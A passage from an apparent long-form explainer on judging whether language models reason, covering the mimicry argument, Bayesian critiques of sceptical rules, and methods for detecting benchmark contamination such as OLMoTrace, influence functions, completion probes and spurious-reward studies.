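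A toy that says "hello" when switched on has the same structure. The sound resembles a human greeting because the designer expected a child to hear it as one, and it is no evidence that the toy intends to greet anybody. The full argument has three steps:

1. If something is a mimic, its having S2 is not normally enough to infer that it has F.
2. Many AI systems are consciousness mimics. They have features that in humans indicate consciousness, and the best explanation of those features is that they were modelled on ours for an audience that reads them in that way.
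3. So, for those systems, we cannot infer consciousness from those features.

The way developers train a base model supports the second step. Training reinforces a pattern only because it matches human text. Different texts would therefore have changed the model's answers even if the world had been the same, but a different world could have changed them only by changing the texts.

Schwitzgebel and Pober claim only that the systems' behaviour doesn't establish consciousness, not that the systems lack it. One can still argue for F directly, or argue that a system could not produce S2 without F. For consciousness, they doubt that either kind of argument would be widely accepted, because there is no agreed theory to base it on.

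They also think that an alien who behaved just as impressively would deserve the benefit of the doubt, because we would have no reason to think it was a mimic. Gilestro tests this kind of asymmetry by imagining that someone recovers one of our language models from an extraterrestrial probe, with its behaviour and internal workings unchanged but its history missing. Many people would credit it with more intelligence than they credit the same model now. He accepts that a system's history is evidence, but asks how much it should count once there is plenty of evidence about the system itself. A missing history would stop us from checking whether the model had memorised its answers, but it would not make memorisation any less likely.

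#### From consciousness to knowledge

Schwitzgebel and Pober apply the argument to knowledge as well as consciousness. When a person writes that the capital of California is Sacramento, this reliably indicates that the person knows it. They say we can't infer the same when ChatGPT gives that answer, because the answer is modelled on human text containing the same fact. An earlier version, Schwitzgebel's *The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024), also says that a much simpler model, trained on a few copies of that sentence, might print the same words without knowing anything.

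A single sentence is little evidence that a model knows anything in a richer sense. Almost any model trained on English text would print it either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Correct answers to further questions would be stronger evidence. For example, one could ask whether a traveller driving north from Los Angeles to the state capital would pass San Diego, and then change the starting point. A simple model with only a few copies of the sentence to draw on could not answer these questions.

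Schwitzgebel expects this difficulty. He says that when a model writes something new, one can describe what it imitates more abstractly, for instance as a summary of *Hamlet*, or even as a sensible answer to an absurd question. But imitation explains less as the description becomes more abstract. A model can print a common sentence without knowledge by reproducing its exact words, but reproducing the pattern "sensible answer to an absurd question" doesn't explain how it finds an answer that is sensible.

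#### Whether it carries over to reasoning

Mimicry can explain much of a mathematical solution, including why the model begins with "Let", splits the problem into cases and ends with a confident sentence, since human solutions do the same. It does not by itself explain why the model gets the correct answer to the letters problem, 821. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a system that copied only the style would be right about once in a thousand attempts. The main other explanations for the correct answer are recall, a shortcut, outside help and derivation.

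A reader using the name TWOE similarly argued, in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, that a program that mimics a world-class chess player is a chess player. A butterfly's wing pattern is easy to fake because it has no necessary connection with toxicity, but good moves in new chess positions are hard to fake. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow this argument, that S2 requires F, and use it themselves when they say that the obvious way for an animal to act reliably as if it had a long-term memory, over evolutionary time, is to have one.

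The chess reply still depends on the setting. Jones, in Block's example, was only passing on grandmasters' moves. Good moves show that there is a chess player somewhere, but one has to rule out a stored game, a hidden expert and any other outside source before attributing the skill to the program.

The definition of mimicry creates another difficulty for the extension to reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that copying someone to succeed at a task is not mimicry. If you follow another person's route across stepping stones to keep your feet dry, you imitate that person, but not to get a reaction from anyone. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that later training can reward a model for correct answers or for reaching goals, and that such models are no longer pure mimics. In their view, patterns from the original training on text are still the main reason current models produce text that we can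 interpret. They say the mimicry argument would no longer apply if developers could train models mainly by rewarding real-world success.

The mimicry argument applies only partly to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The reward for 821 depends on an automatic check, not on whether a reader would take the answer as a sign of intelligence. But the check does not assess the explanation printed above the answer. If people also rate the explanations, training may favour those that seem careful to a reader, which is much closer to mimicry. The argument is therefore stronger against a persuasive explanation than against a correct answer to a new problem.

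A cruder form of the argument, that a model is just a next-token predictor and so cannot reason, fails because a simple objective can produce a complicated system. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that one could equally call humans "next-child producers", since evolution selected us for leaving descendants. The analogy shows that the objective alone does not rule out reasoning, but it gives no positive reason to think that a model reasons, and Hussain and colleagues say they are not trying to offer one.

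They also complain that people who attribute a model's success to memorisation often give no evidence of how far it relied on memory, don't explain why memory should conflict with cognition, and forget that humans use memory in reasoning tasks too. In asking for evidence, they are asking for an estimate like the 0.8 in the example. The other two complaints have less force against doubts about the process claim, because that claim excludes recall by definition. They would matter against the argument that a model has no cognition of any kind because it remembers things.

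### The rule that behaviour is no evidence

If people see minds too readily, as ELIZA's users did, one remedy is to ignore behaviour until there is a theoretical reason to take it seriously. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) finds this rule in the work of the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and shows that it has a strange consequence.

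Let H be the claim that a system has some cognitive capacity and E its success on a test. Let A be the claim that it has a theoretical feature that makes the test relevant. For Bender and Koller, this feature would be symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. Rushing states the rule as four conditions:

- P(H | E) = P(H). Success alone does not change the probability of the capacity.
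- P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the feature is present, success supports the capacity.
- P(H | not-E, not-A) < P(H | not-A). If the feature is absent, failure counts against the capacity.
- P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). After a success, learning that the feature is present makes the capacity more probable.

Each claim looks reasonable to someone worried about reading too much into behaviour. Together they imply that a system is more likely to have the feature if it fails the test than if it passes (P(A | not-E) > P(A | E)).

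An invented example shows why. Suppose the capacity has a probability of 0.5 before we know the test result or whether the feature is present. The table gives its probability once we know both.

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Failure | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The rule requires each row to average 0.5, because the test result alone must make no difference. The success row averages 0.5 only if the feature has a probability of one third, since 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. The failure row does so only if the probability is two thirds, so passing the test makes the feature less likely.

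The general proof works the same way. Let x be the probability of the feature after a success and y its probability after a failure. Under the conditions, each figure in the success row is higher than the one below it, and success with the feature is a better sign than success without it. If x were at least as large as y, the success row would therefore have the higher average. Under the rule, the averages are equal, so x must be smaller than y.

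In Rushing's illustration, the rule makes a trash can more likely to have symbol grounding when it fails to answer our questions, and an undergraduate less likely to have it when they answer them. The rule's proponents don't believe this. They think the feature helps produce the capacity, which in turn helps produce the behaviour, so success should be evidence of both the feature and the capacity.

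A sceptic can avoid the result by being certain that the feature is absent and that the capacity is impossible without it. The sceptic then gives the capacity a probability of zero whatever the model does, and so can't cite the model's mistakes as evidence against the capacity.

#### Weaker rules

Rushing also considers a rule on which success counts for very little. Suppose it raises the probability of the capacity by a small amount, ε. It follows that

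P(H | E) − P(H | not-E) = ε / P(not-E).

If the right-hand side is tiny, success and failure are nearly equivalent, and he argues that the absurd result returns in most cases. If it is not tiny, then P(not-E) must be tiny, so we expect almost everything to write poems and solve equations.

This dilemma is less damaging than the original result. His own theorem shows only that avoiding the absurdity requires behaviour to make little difference either when the feature is present or when it is absent, and the sceptic already accepts the latter. Suppose the feature has a probability of 2 per cent after a success and 1 per cent after a failure. If the feature is present, the capacity has a probability of 90 per cent after a success and 50 per cent after a failure. If it is absent, those probabilities are 2 per cent and 1 per cent. Overall, the capacity then has a probability of about 3.8 per cent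 after a success and 1.5 per cent after a failure. Success makes little absolute difference to the probability of the capacity, but it still supports the feature. This sceptic is consistent, provided the feature really is that rare.

Whether an output shows "very little" also depends on how evidence is measured. Rushing measures it by the change in probability, which is small whenever the starting probability is small. The answer to the private problem, with its ratio of 15, raised a claim's probability from 50 per cent to 94 per cent, but it would raise a probability of 0.1 per cent to only 1.5 per cent. The evidence is equally strong in both cases. A sceptic should therefore say whether the evidence is weak or the claim was already improbable.

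The likelihood ratio suggests a weaker rule, on which behaviour always counts as evidence but how much it counts depends on K. This rule seems at first to lead to the same absurdity. Suppose the odds on R are even for the popular problem. Success is informative if the training data contained no near-duplicate of the problem, which has a probability of 20 per cent before the model answers. A wrong answer raises this probability to 64 per cent, and a right answer lowers it to 11 per cent. Failure therefore makes the condition for an informative test more likely, as in Rushing's theorem.

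Here, though, the result is sensible, because a wrong answer does suggest that the model hadn't seen the problem. The result was absurd for symbol grounding because grounding is supposed to help a system succeed, whereas the absence of a duplicate makes success harder. For features that do help, such as an internal method for counting pairings, the rule allows success to raise the probability that the model has them. The rule avoids the absurdity because it never requires a claim to be equally probable after success and after failure.

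Rushing's own proposal is similar. He suggests that we consider several causal models of how a system might produce the behaviour, weight each by its probability, and update the weights as results come in. So when a system does something that a favoured theory of cognition ruled out, the theory should lose credibility too. This is a useful correction to the ratio above, which treats K as fixed. In practice, people include some theory in K, and a surprising output can be a reason to revise that theory.

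### What would change a sceptic's mind

Gilestro demands that sceptics name a result that would convince them, and sets three constraints. The criterion has to be operational, meaning somebody could run the test and measure the outcome, so "genuine understanding" doesn't qualify. Sceptics have to apply it consistently, giving the same credit to a person or an animal that meets it. And they have to fix it before the result arrives and accept the result even if it contradicts their view.

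For the letters problem, a sceptic might accept the process claim if the model met two conditions. It would have to solve at least 80 of 100 counting problems that mathematicians write after its training ends, without tools and in one attempt each. Changing a number in its working would also have to change its final answer to match. Somebody could run this test, and a student who passed it would get the same credit. It would also be fair to ask defenders which failures would make them withdraw the claim. Gilestro suggests asking what failures should lower our estimate of a system.

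He lists seven warning signs in sceptical arguments, and treats any one of these three as enough to condemn a position:

- No possible evidence would change the sceptic's mind.
- The system is said to lack some quality that nobody could observe.
- The conclusion follows from what kind of thing the system is, whatever it does.

He treats the other four as suspicious only when they form a pattern: holding people and machines to different standards, changing criteria once a system meets them, objecting to how a system works instead of what it does, and treating training as a disqualification. This caution is right, particularly about changing criteria, because a model that can't reason is more likely to pass a benchmark once it has leaked, and asking for a new one is then good practice.

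The objection to unobservable qualities can be stated with likelihood ratios. Suppose a critic says that real intelligence requires an essence, and that systems with and without it would have exactly the same behavior and internal workings. Every possible observation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so none can change the critic's probability that a system has the essence. Gilestro contrasts such an essence with electrons and genes, which are also unobservable but make a difference to what we observe.

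Gilestro brings a similar charge against the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who has argued that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only the form of text. Together these claims imply that the models lack intelligence, without any test of a model. A demanding definition of intelligence is acceptable, but the claim that models process only form is meant to be a fact about them, so some observation should bear on it. Gilestro says he would withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender specified one.

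His account of how to combine the evidence needs a small correction. In one passage he treats behaviour as the likelihood and puts facts about a system's design and training into the prior, the probability before seeing the behaviour. But training data also affects how likely a correct answer would be without reasoning. In the worked example, the popular problem and the private one had the same prior, so the difference in the result came entirely from the training data. His later formula is better because it lets both kinds of evidence affect the likelihood.

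#### Checking for contamination and dismissing everything by it

Gilestro distinguishes checking for contamination from blanket dismissal. Checking is an ordinary part of testing a model, and testers can do it by keeping questions secret, writing new ones after training or auditing the data. Blanket dismissal means rejecting any result because of contamination, whatever checks the testers made, without saying what would answer the objection. In the worked example, a tester who checks estimates the chance of a near-duplicate, while blanket dismissal amounts to setting it at 1 for every problem. The ratio for a right answer is then 0.95, so a correct answer would count slightly against reasoning.

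*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes a more measured sceptical position. It argues that one can rarely rule out contamination and that this weakens the inference from a score to a capability, without claiming that every high score is contaminated. That is correct, but the weakened evidence could have a likelihood ratio of 15 or of only 1.2. If the risk of contamination is small enough, a high score may still be strong evidence, even though nobody can rule the risk out.

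Gilestro cites a 2026 study by Feng and colleagues as an example of proper checking. They ran a mathematical research agent, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 open conjectures from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent found apparently new solutions to five, which mathematicians verified. The researchers also searched the agent's reasoning traces for signs of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without saying so.

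Gilestro thinks the contamination objection applies most easily to old benchmarks, less easily to formally checked solutions, and least easily to new problems whose solutions a computer has checked. The order is reasonable, but recall is less likely because the problem is new, not because the solution was checked. A proof checker establishes that a proof is correct, and a model can recall a correct proof as easily as an incorrect one.

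#### Sceptical positions that survive

Gilestro considers only some scepticism defective. He also sets out seven stronger sceptical positions, which all accept the experimental results but deny that they settle the question of intelligence.

| Position | What it holds | Gilestro's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The model's symbols have no causal connection with perception and action | Relevant, unsettled |
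| Normativity | The model follows norms of correct language without recognising them as norms | Relevant, unsettled |
| Training objective | Learning to predict human discourse may produce a simulator of discourse, not an agent that takes part in it | Relevant, unsettled |
| Agency | A base model has no goals of its own and no continuing projects | Reasonable about particular systems, defective if nothing could ever answer it |
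| Evaluation | Benchmarks reward fluency and test-taking skill | Reasonable about particular tests, defective if nothing could ever answer it |
| Embodiment | A system that has never had a body cannot mean what we mean | Legitimate, but mostly about meaning |
| Social practice | Understanding a language requires taking part in practices such as promising and being held to account | Legitimate, but mostly about meaning and agency |

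Most of these positions do not affect the process claim. A system without a body, a promise to keep or a goal of its own could still count the pairings in the letters problem by steps that depend on the problem. Grounding matters more when the problem is about the physical world. The evaluation position directly affects the process claim, because when a test rewards test-taking skill, a high score is more probable without reasoning, so the likelihood ratio is lower.

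A person can therefore accept that a model reasons about counting problems and remain undecided about whether it understands its own words. Gilestro calls this disciplined agnosticism, provided the person says which question is still open and what would help answer it. He also argues that flatly denying intelligence to language models is no longer a safe default and now needs its own evidence. This may justify starting from higher odds, but it does not make a leaked problem a better test. A teacher who starts 90 per cent sure that a model can reason should be only about 91 per cent sure after it solves the popular problem, while one who starts at 5 per cent should rise to about 45 per cent after it solves the private one.

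## Finding out what the model was trained on

To judge how much a correct answer should count as evidence of reasoning, a teacher needs the probability that the problem was in the model's training data. That might be 0.8 for an old, popular problem and 0.01 for a private one, but both figures are guesses until somebody checks. How closely someone can check depends on their access. Anyone can search training data that a developer has published. A researcher who also has the model's parameters can estimate which documents made an answer more likely. Most people have neither the data nor the parameters, and must rely on the model's outputs and what the developer discloses.

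### Searching an open corpus for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models together with all their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in that data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds.

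The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the corpus in order of the text that starts there, much as a dictionary orders words. To find the longest match for the text starting at a given token of the answer, the tool looks up where that text would fall in the list. One lookup is enough because the longest match is always at one of the two neighbouring entries. The tool repeats this from every token and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance.

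In one of their examples, OLMo correctly solves a combinatorics problem from the 2024 AIME. The tool finds one line of its working, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, in the post-training data. This line calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which could come up in hundreds of problems. The model may have learned the step from that data, but the match doesn't show that it had seen the problem. In the letters problem, a match for the whole two-case argument would be much stronger evidence that the model had seen the solution than a match for the total of 10,395 pairings. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents the tool finds as causes of the output.

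Exact matching can overstate copying or fail to identify its source. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not occur in full anywhere in the corpus. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool loses track of copied code when variables are renamed, because each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many documents share. For passages longer than about 15 tokens, the true source no longer ranked first.

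*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found little copying. Of the tokens that did match the training data, 86 per cent were in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1 per cent in the decision. The low figure for decisions is weak evidence that the model did not copy them, since a decision of a few words contains little text to match. A model can also reuse an argument from its training data in different words.

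### Searching by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates. These are training items that are worded differently from a test item but rest on the same idea, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one test item asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. A function in the training data does the same job by calling itself on each sublist, and it uses different names, so a word-for-word search would not connect the two.

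The researchers searched the data behind Olmo 3, a later model family from the same institute. They took a 1 per cent random sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each item into a list of numbers, so that items with similar content got similar lists. For each test item, they picked candidates from the most similar 0.1 per cent of training items, and a language model judged whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

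The search covered four benchmarks:

- **MBPP** consists of basic Python exercises. Every item had at least one semantic duplicate.
- **CodeForces** consists of competitive programming problems. 75.9 per cent had at least one, and the easier problems were more likely to have one.
- **ZebraLogic** consists of logic puzzles. At least 49.5 per cent of its test set was in the reinforcement learning data word for word, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.
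- **MuSR** sets reasoning problems in short stories. The researchers found no duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard their percentages as lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and checked a limited number of candidates. But the percentages could also be too high, because the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates in a test on 190 pairs that people had labelled. With at least 100 candidates for each problem, an error rate of 1 per cent would give 63 per cent of problems at least one false duplicate. The CodeForces figure therefore depends on how well the second check worked. The MBPP figure is more reliable, because about 40 per cent of the closest candidates were duplicates.

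Developers try to remove test items from their training data, usually by searching for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 per cent of those from MBPP.

#### What the duplicates do to scores

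To measure the effect, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items of both halves, and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark and score before | Training items | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% (28.3% before) |
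| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% (50.1% before) |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% (55.3% before) |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on stories whose duplicates it had never seen. Training on items that were similar but not duplicates hardly changed the score. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain *shallow generalisation* when it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. If this is common, holding back half of a benchmark does not protect it, because training on the other half can raise the score almost as much as training on the held-back half would.

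The evidence that gains stay within a benchmark is much weaker than the evidence that they spread through it. The related benchmark for MuSR was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent, where guessing would score about 24 per cent. A model scoring so close to chance may get better at reasoning about stories without scoring higher on very hard ones. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which are not very closely related to logic puzzles. Only MBPP had a good comparison. This was HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, on which the model scored well above zero, and the semantic duplicates raised that score by almost 12 points. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems. Given their results, gains may well transfer when the second benchmark is similar enough and easy enough for them to show.

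Part of the improvement may also have come from the solutions. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the reasoning in the training examples, and the gains were larger when a better model wrote it.

A final experiment used a more realistic rate of duplicates. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given item. They trained two versions of each of three base models, one on 10,000 ordinary examples and the other with 500 of these replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each item in half of MuSR. On the other half, the contaminated models scored about 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. The estimated rate also comes from elementary programming exercises, which are very common in code, and a benchmark of unusual problems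 would probably have far fewer duplicates.

### Tracing an answer to the documents behind it

Finding a duplicate of a model's answer in the training data does not show that the model used it. Researchers could test this directly by removing the document, training the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. Repeating this for each of billions of documents is impractical, so they estimate the result with *influence functions*, a technique from statistics.

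Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, L, which measures how improbable the model finds a text. For any text, one can calculate the gradient ∇L, the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest. The influence of a training document z on an answer q is then roughly

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. Without H, the score is high when the same parameter changes would make both texts more probable. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and including it corrects for how much more easily a document can shift some parameters than others. H is far too large to calculate for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true for language models.

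Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to test whether models retrieve the answers to reasoning questions. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions each. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain, and the reasoning questions were simple mathematics that the models could do reliably: arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of the line through two points, and linear equations. They then scored 5 million passages from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer.

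The answer to a factual question was among the 500 most influential passages 55 per cent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 per cent of the time for the larger model. For the reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer among the top 500 only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though they counted answers whose steps were spread over several passages. This was not just because the data lacked the answers, since for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found answers to individual steps in less influential passages among the 5 million.

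The most influential passages for the slope questions included worked procedures, such as JavaScript functions that compute (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and textbook exercises that give the formula. At least one such passage was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas answers to factual questions mostly depended on different passages. This makes sense because a slope formula works with any numbers, while the height of Everest is useful for one question. Control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning mostly showed no such pattern, although some of the shared influence seemed to come from the way the steps were formatted.

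These results support the process claim for simple mathematics, and they suggest how a model could learn to derive answers from text. They are weaker evidence about hard problems. The passages were a small random sample of the pretraining data, so the researchers would probably have missed a single page with the exact solution. Ruis and colleagues reply that models are unlikely to rely on such rare pages for subtracting and multiplying small numbers. That is convincing for (7 − 4) × 7, but one rare page might matter for a competition problem. The researchers also ignored the influence of post-training data.

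#### Testing the method itself

Later studies have extended or tested the method but have not repeated the experiment. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to post-training data and found that hard mathematics problems and easier coding tasks had the most influence on reasoning. It covers post-training, which Ruis and colleagues left out, but does not check whether the influence scores are reliable.

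In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions identify the sentences a model learned from. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical rule or stated a particular fact. If only the first model learned the rule or fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, so influence functions should rank those sentences highly.

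The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that came from the right set depended on what the model had learned. It reached 86 per cent for a rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars". For the rule behind "the boy hurt himself", it was at most 30 per cent, though many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, it was at most 35 per cent. In the models trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, for example Paris but not France.

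Sindlinger and colleagues say that earlier work, including that of Ruis and colleagues, had not verified that highly ranked documents have the relevant property. This is a little harsh, since Ruis and colleagues read the top passages. In a separate test on a model's fine-tuning data, they removed the influential documents and retrained the model, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. They could not run this test on the pretraining data.

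If influence functions often fail to find the source of a fact that the model certainly learned from the data, then their failure to find the answer to a sum does not rule out that the model retrieved it. The new results therefore weaken the argument that answers were missing from the top passages more than the argument that procedures were there. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions still needs an explanation, because the same method produced both results. The new figures also come from small models and single training runs, which limits how far they apply to models like Cohere's.

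Retraining is more reliable than estimating when there is enough compute for it. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a version that needs less compute, which alters selected pretraining documents and retrains OLMo models on them from an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Its experiments cover facts, gender bias and multiple-choice questions, but researchers could use the same procedure to remove every worked example of a method and see whether the model still finds it.

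### Working from outputs alone

A *completion probe* can test whether a model has memorized a question, even without access to the training data. It gives the model the first part of the question and checks whether the model can supply the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports using this test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1. One question in MATH-500, a popular benchmark, asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the question exactly and then solved it. Llama continued with a different question.

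The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
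| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

The last two columns show why a probe needs a comparison. Both models could finish some questions from 2025, which were published after the models were released, because competition questions often end with a stock phrase. When the probe left out more of each question, the last 40 per cent, neither model could finish the 2025 questions, but Qwen still completed more than half of those in MATH-500. Nobody could guess that much of so many questions, so this is very strong evidence that they were in Qwen's training data.

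Given 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question, Qwen answered 53.6 per cent correctly, against 2.4 per cent for Llama. This is weaker evidence that Qwen recalls the answers, because it may have recalled the rest of the question and worked out the answer. Wu and colleagues think the training data probably also included worked solutions, since the responses contained coherent reasoning and valid Python code.

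The same idea works on other kinds of test. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites a study in which researchers hid incorrect options from multiple-choice questions and commercial models could guess them. It also reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, in February 2026, after an audit found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. The audit also found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, so contamination can raise scores on a benchmark while errors in the benchmark lower them.

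A failed completion probe is much less informative than a successful one. A model may have learned to solve a problem from a semantic duplicate without being trained on the original wording. It may also have memorized a solution without being able to reproduce the question.

#### Membership tests

A *membership test* is more sensitive, because it does not require the model to recite anything. It measures how surprising the model finds a text, usually by the average over its n tokens,

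−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

and takes an unusually low value as a sign that the text was in the training data. The difficulty is deciding what counts as unusual. A plainly worded problem is unsurprising even to a model that has never seen it. One can compare the result with that of a second model, or with a paraphrase of the same text, but then the conclusion depends on how good the comparison is. Many commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities. And as Spiesberger and colleagues note, tests of this kind usually depend on matching strings, so they are unlikely to detect semantic duplicates.

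*Why machines will still not rule the world* cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. A negative result from any of these tests should therefore not lower the estimated risk of contamination by much.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, propose an audit that doesn't need probabilities. In the control condition, one copy of a model passes a question as fully as it can to a second copy, which answers it. In the other conditions, several copies each delete part of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy sees only their combined versions. The damaged questions should not produce better answers than the intact one, but for several models they did. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that fragments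 of the question had triggered the models' memories of it.

Other explanations are possible. The control used one copy to pass on the question, while the damaged conditions sometimes used several, and several rewordings might make a question clearer. The audit also used only 100 questions. The evidence would be more convincing if the effect disappeared on questions written after the models' training.

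#### New problems

Writing new problems avoids most of these difficulties, because the model cannot have seen a problem that did not exist when the developer collected the data. Qwen's completion rate fell from 20 per cent on the 2024 AIME to zero on the 2025 one, which shows how much a year can matter. But age alone does not determine the rate, since Qwen could complete almost none of MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

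A model can't have trained on a problem written after its training ended, but it may have trained on a very similar one, such as an older version of the same counting problem. If it has a search tool, it can also find the new problem once somebody posts it. The tester also has to know when training ended, including post-training, which may use much more recent data than pretraining. Randomly generated problems are safer still, but programs tend to generate routine ones, such as long sums.

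### The case of the random rewards

A surprising result showed how much can depend on these checks. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but gave rewards unrelated to correctness, and some models still improved. They report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers.

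Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever raised the model's scores must already have been in the model or in the questions. Shao and colleagues thought the training method was amplifying habits from pretraining, in particular a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Someone who saw only the scores might instead conclude that the model had learned to reason better.

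Their explanation relies on clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, for example by a fifth of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.5 then has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is higher than any probability can go, so the limit never restrains it. On this account, random rewards tend to make likely tokens even likelier.

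Wu and colleagues accepted that training made already likely tokens more likely, but argued that on MATH-500 these tokens belonged to remembered answers. Their first evidence was the half-finished questions. For the second, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes, so that no model could have seen them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps. Rewarding correct answers produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. If Qwen's general strength in mathematics had explained the original result, random rewards should have helped here too.

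The comparison was imperfect because it changed the reward as well as the problems. Exact answers to the long sums were so rare that Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for close ones. They also found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500, and that much of the apparent gain came from recovering this loss rather than from memory.

#### Whether contamination is the whole explanation

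Later work partly supports Wu and colleagues. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. It also found a slight improvement on LiveMathBench, whose questions the models had not memorised. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests it had learned to set out its solutions better.

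In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They therefore reject the view that contamination explains all the gains. They also calculate that clipping has too small an effect to teach a model anything directly. In their account, stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for the random rewards to reinforce.

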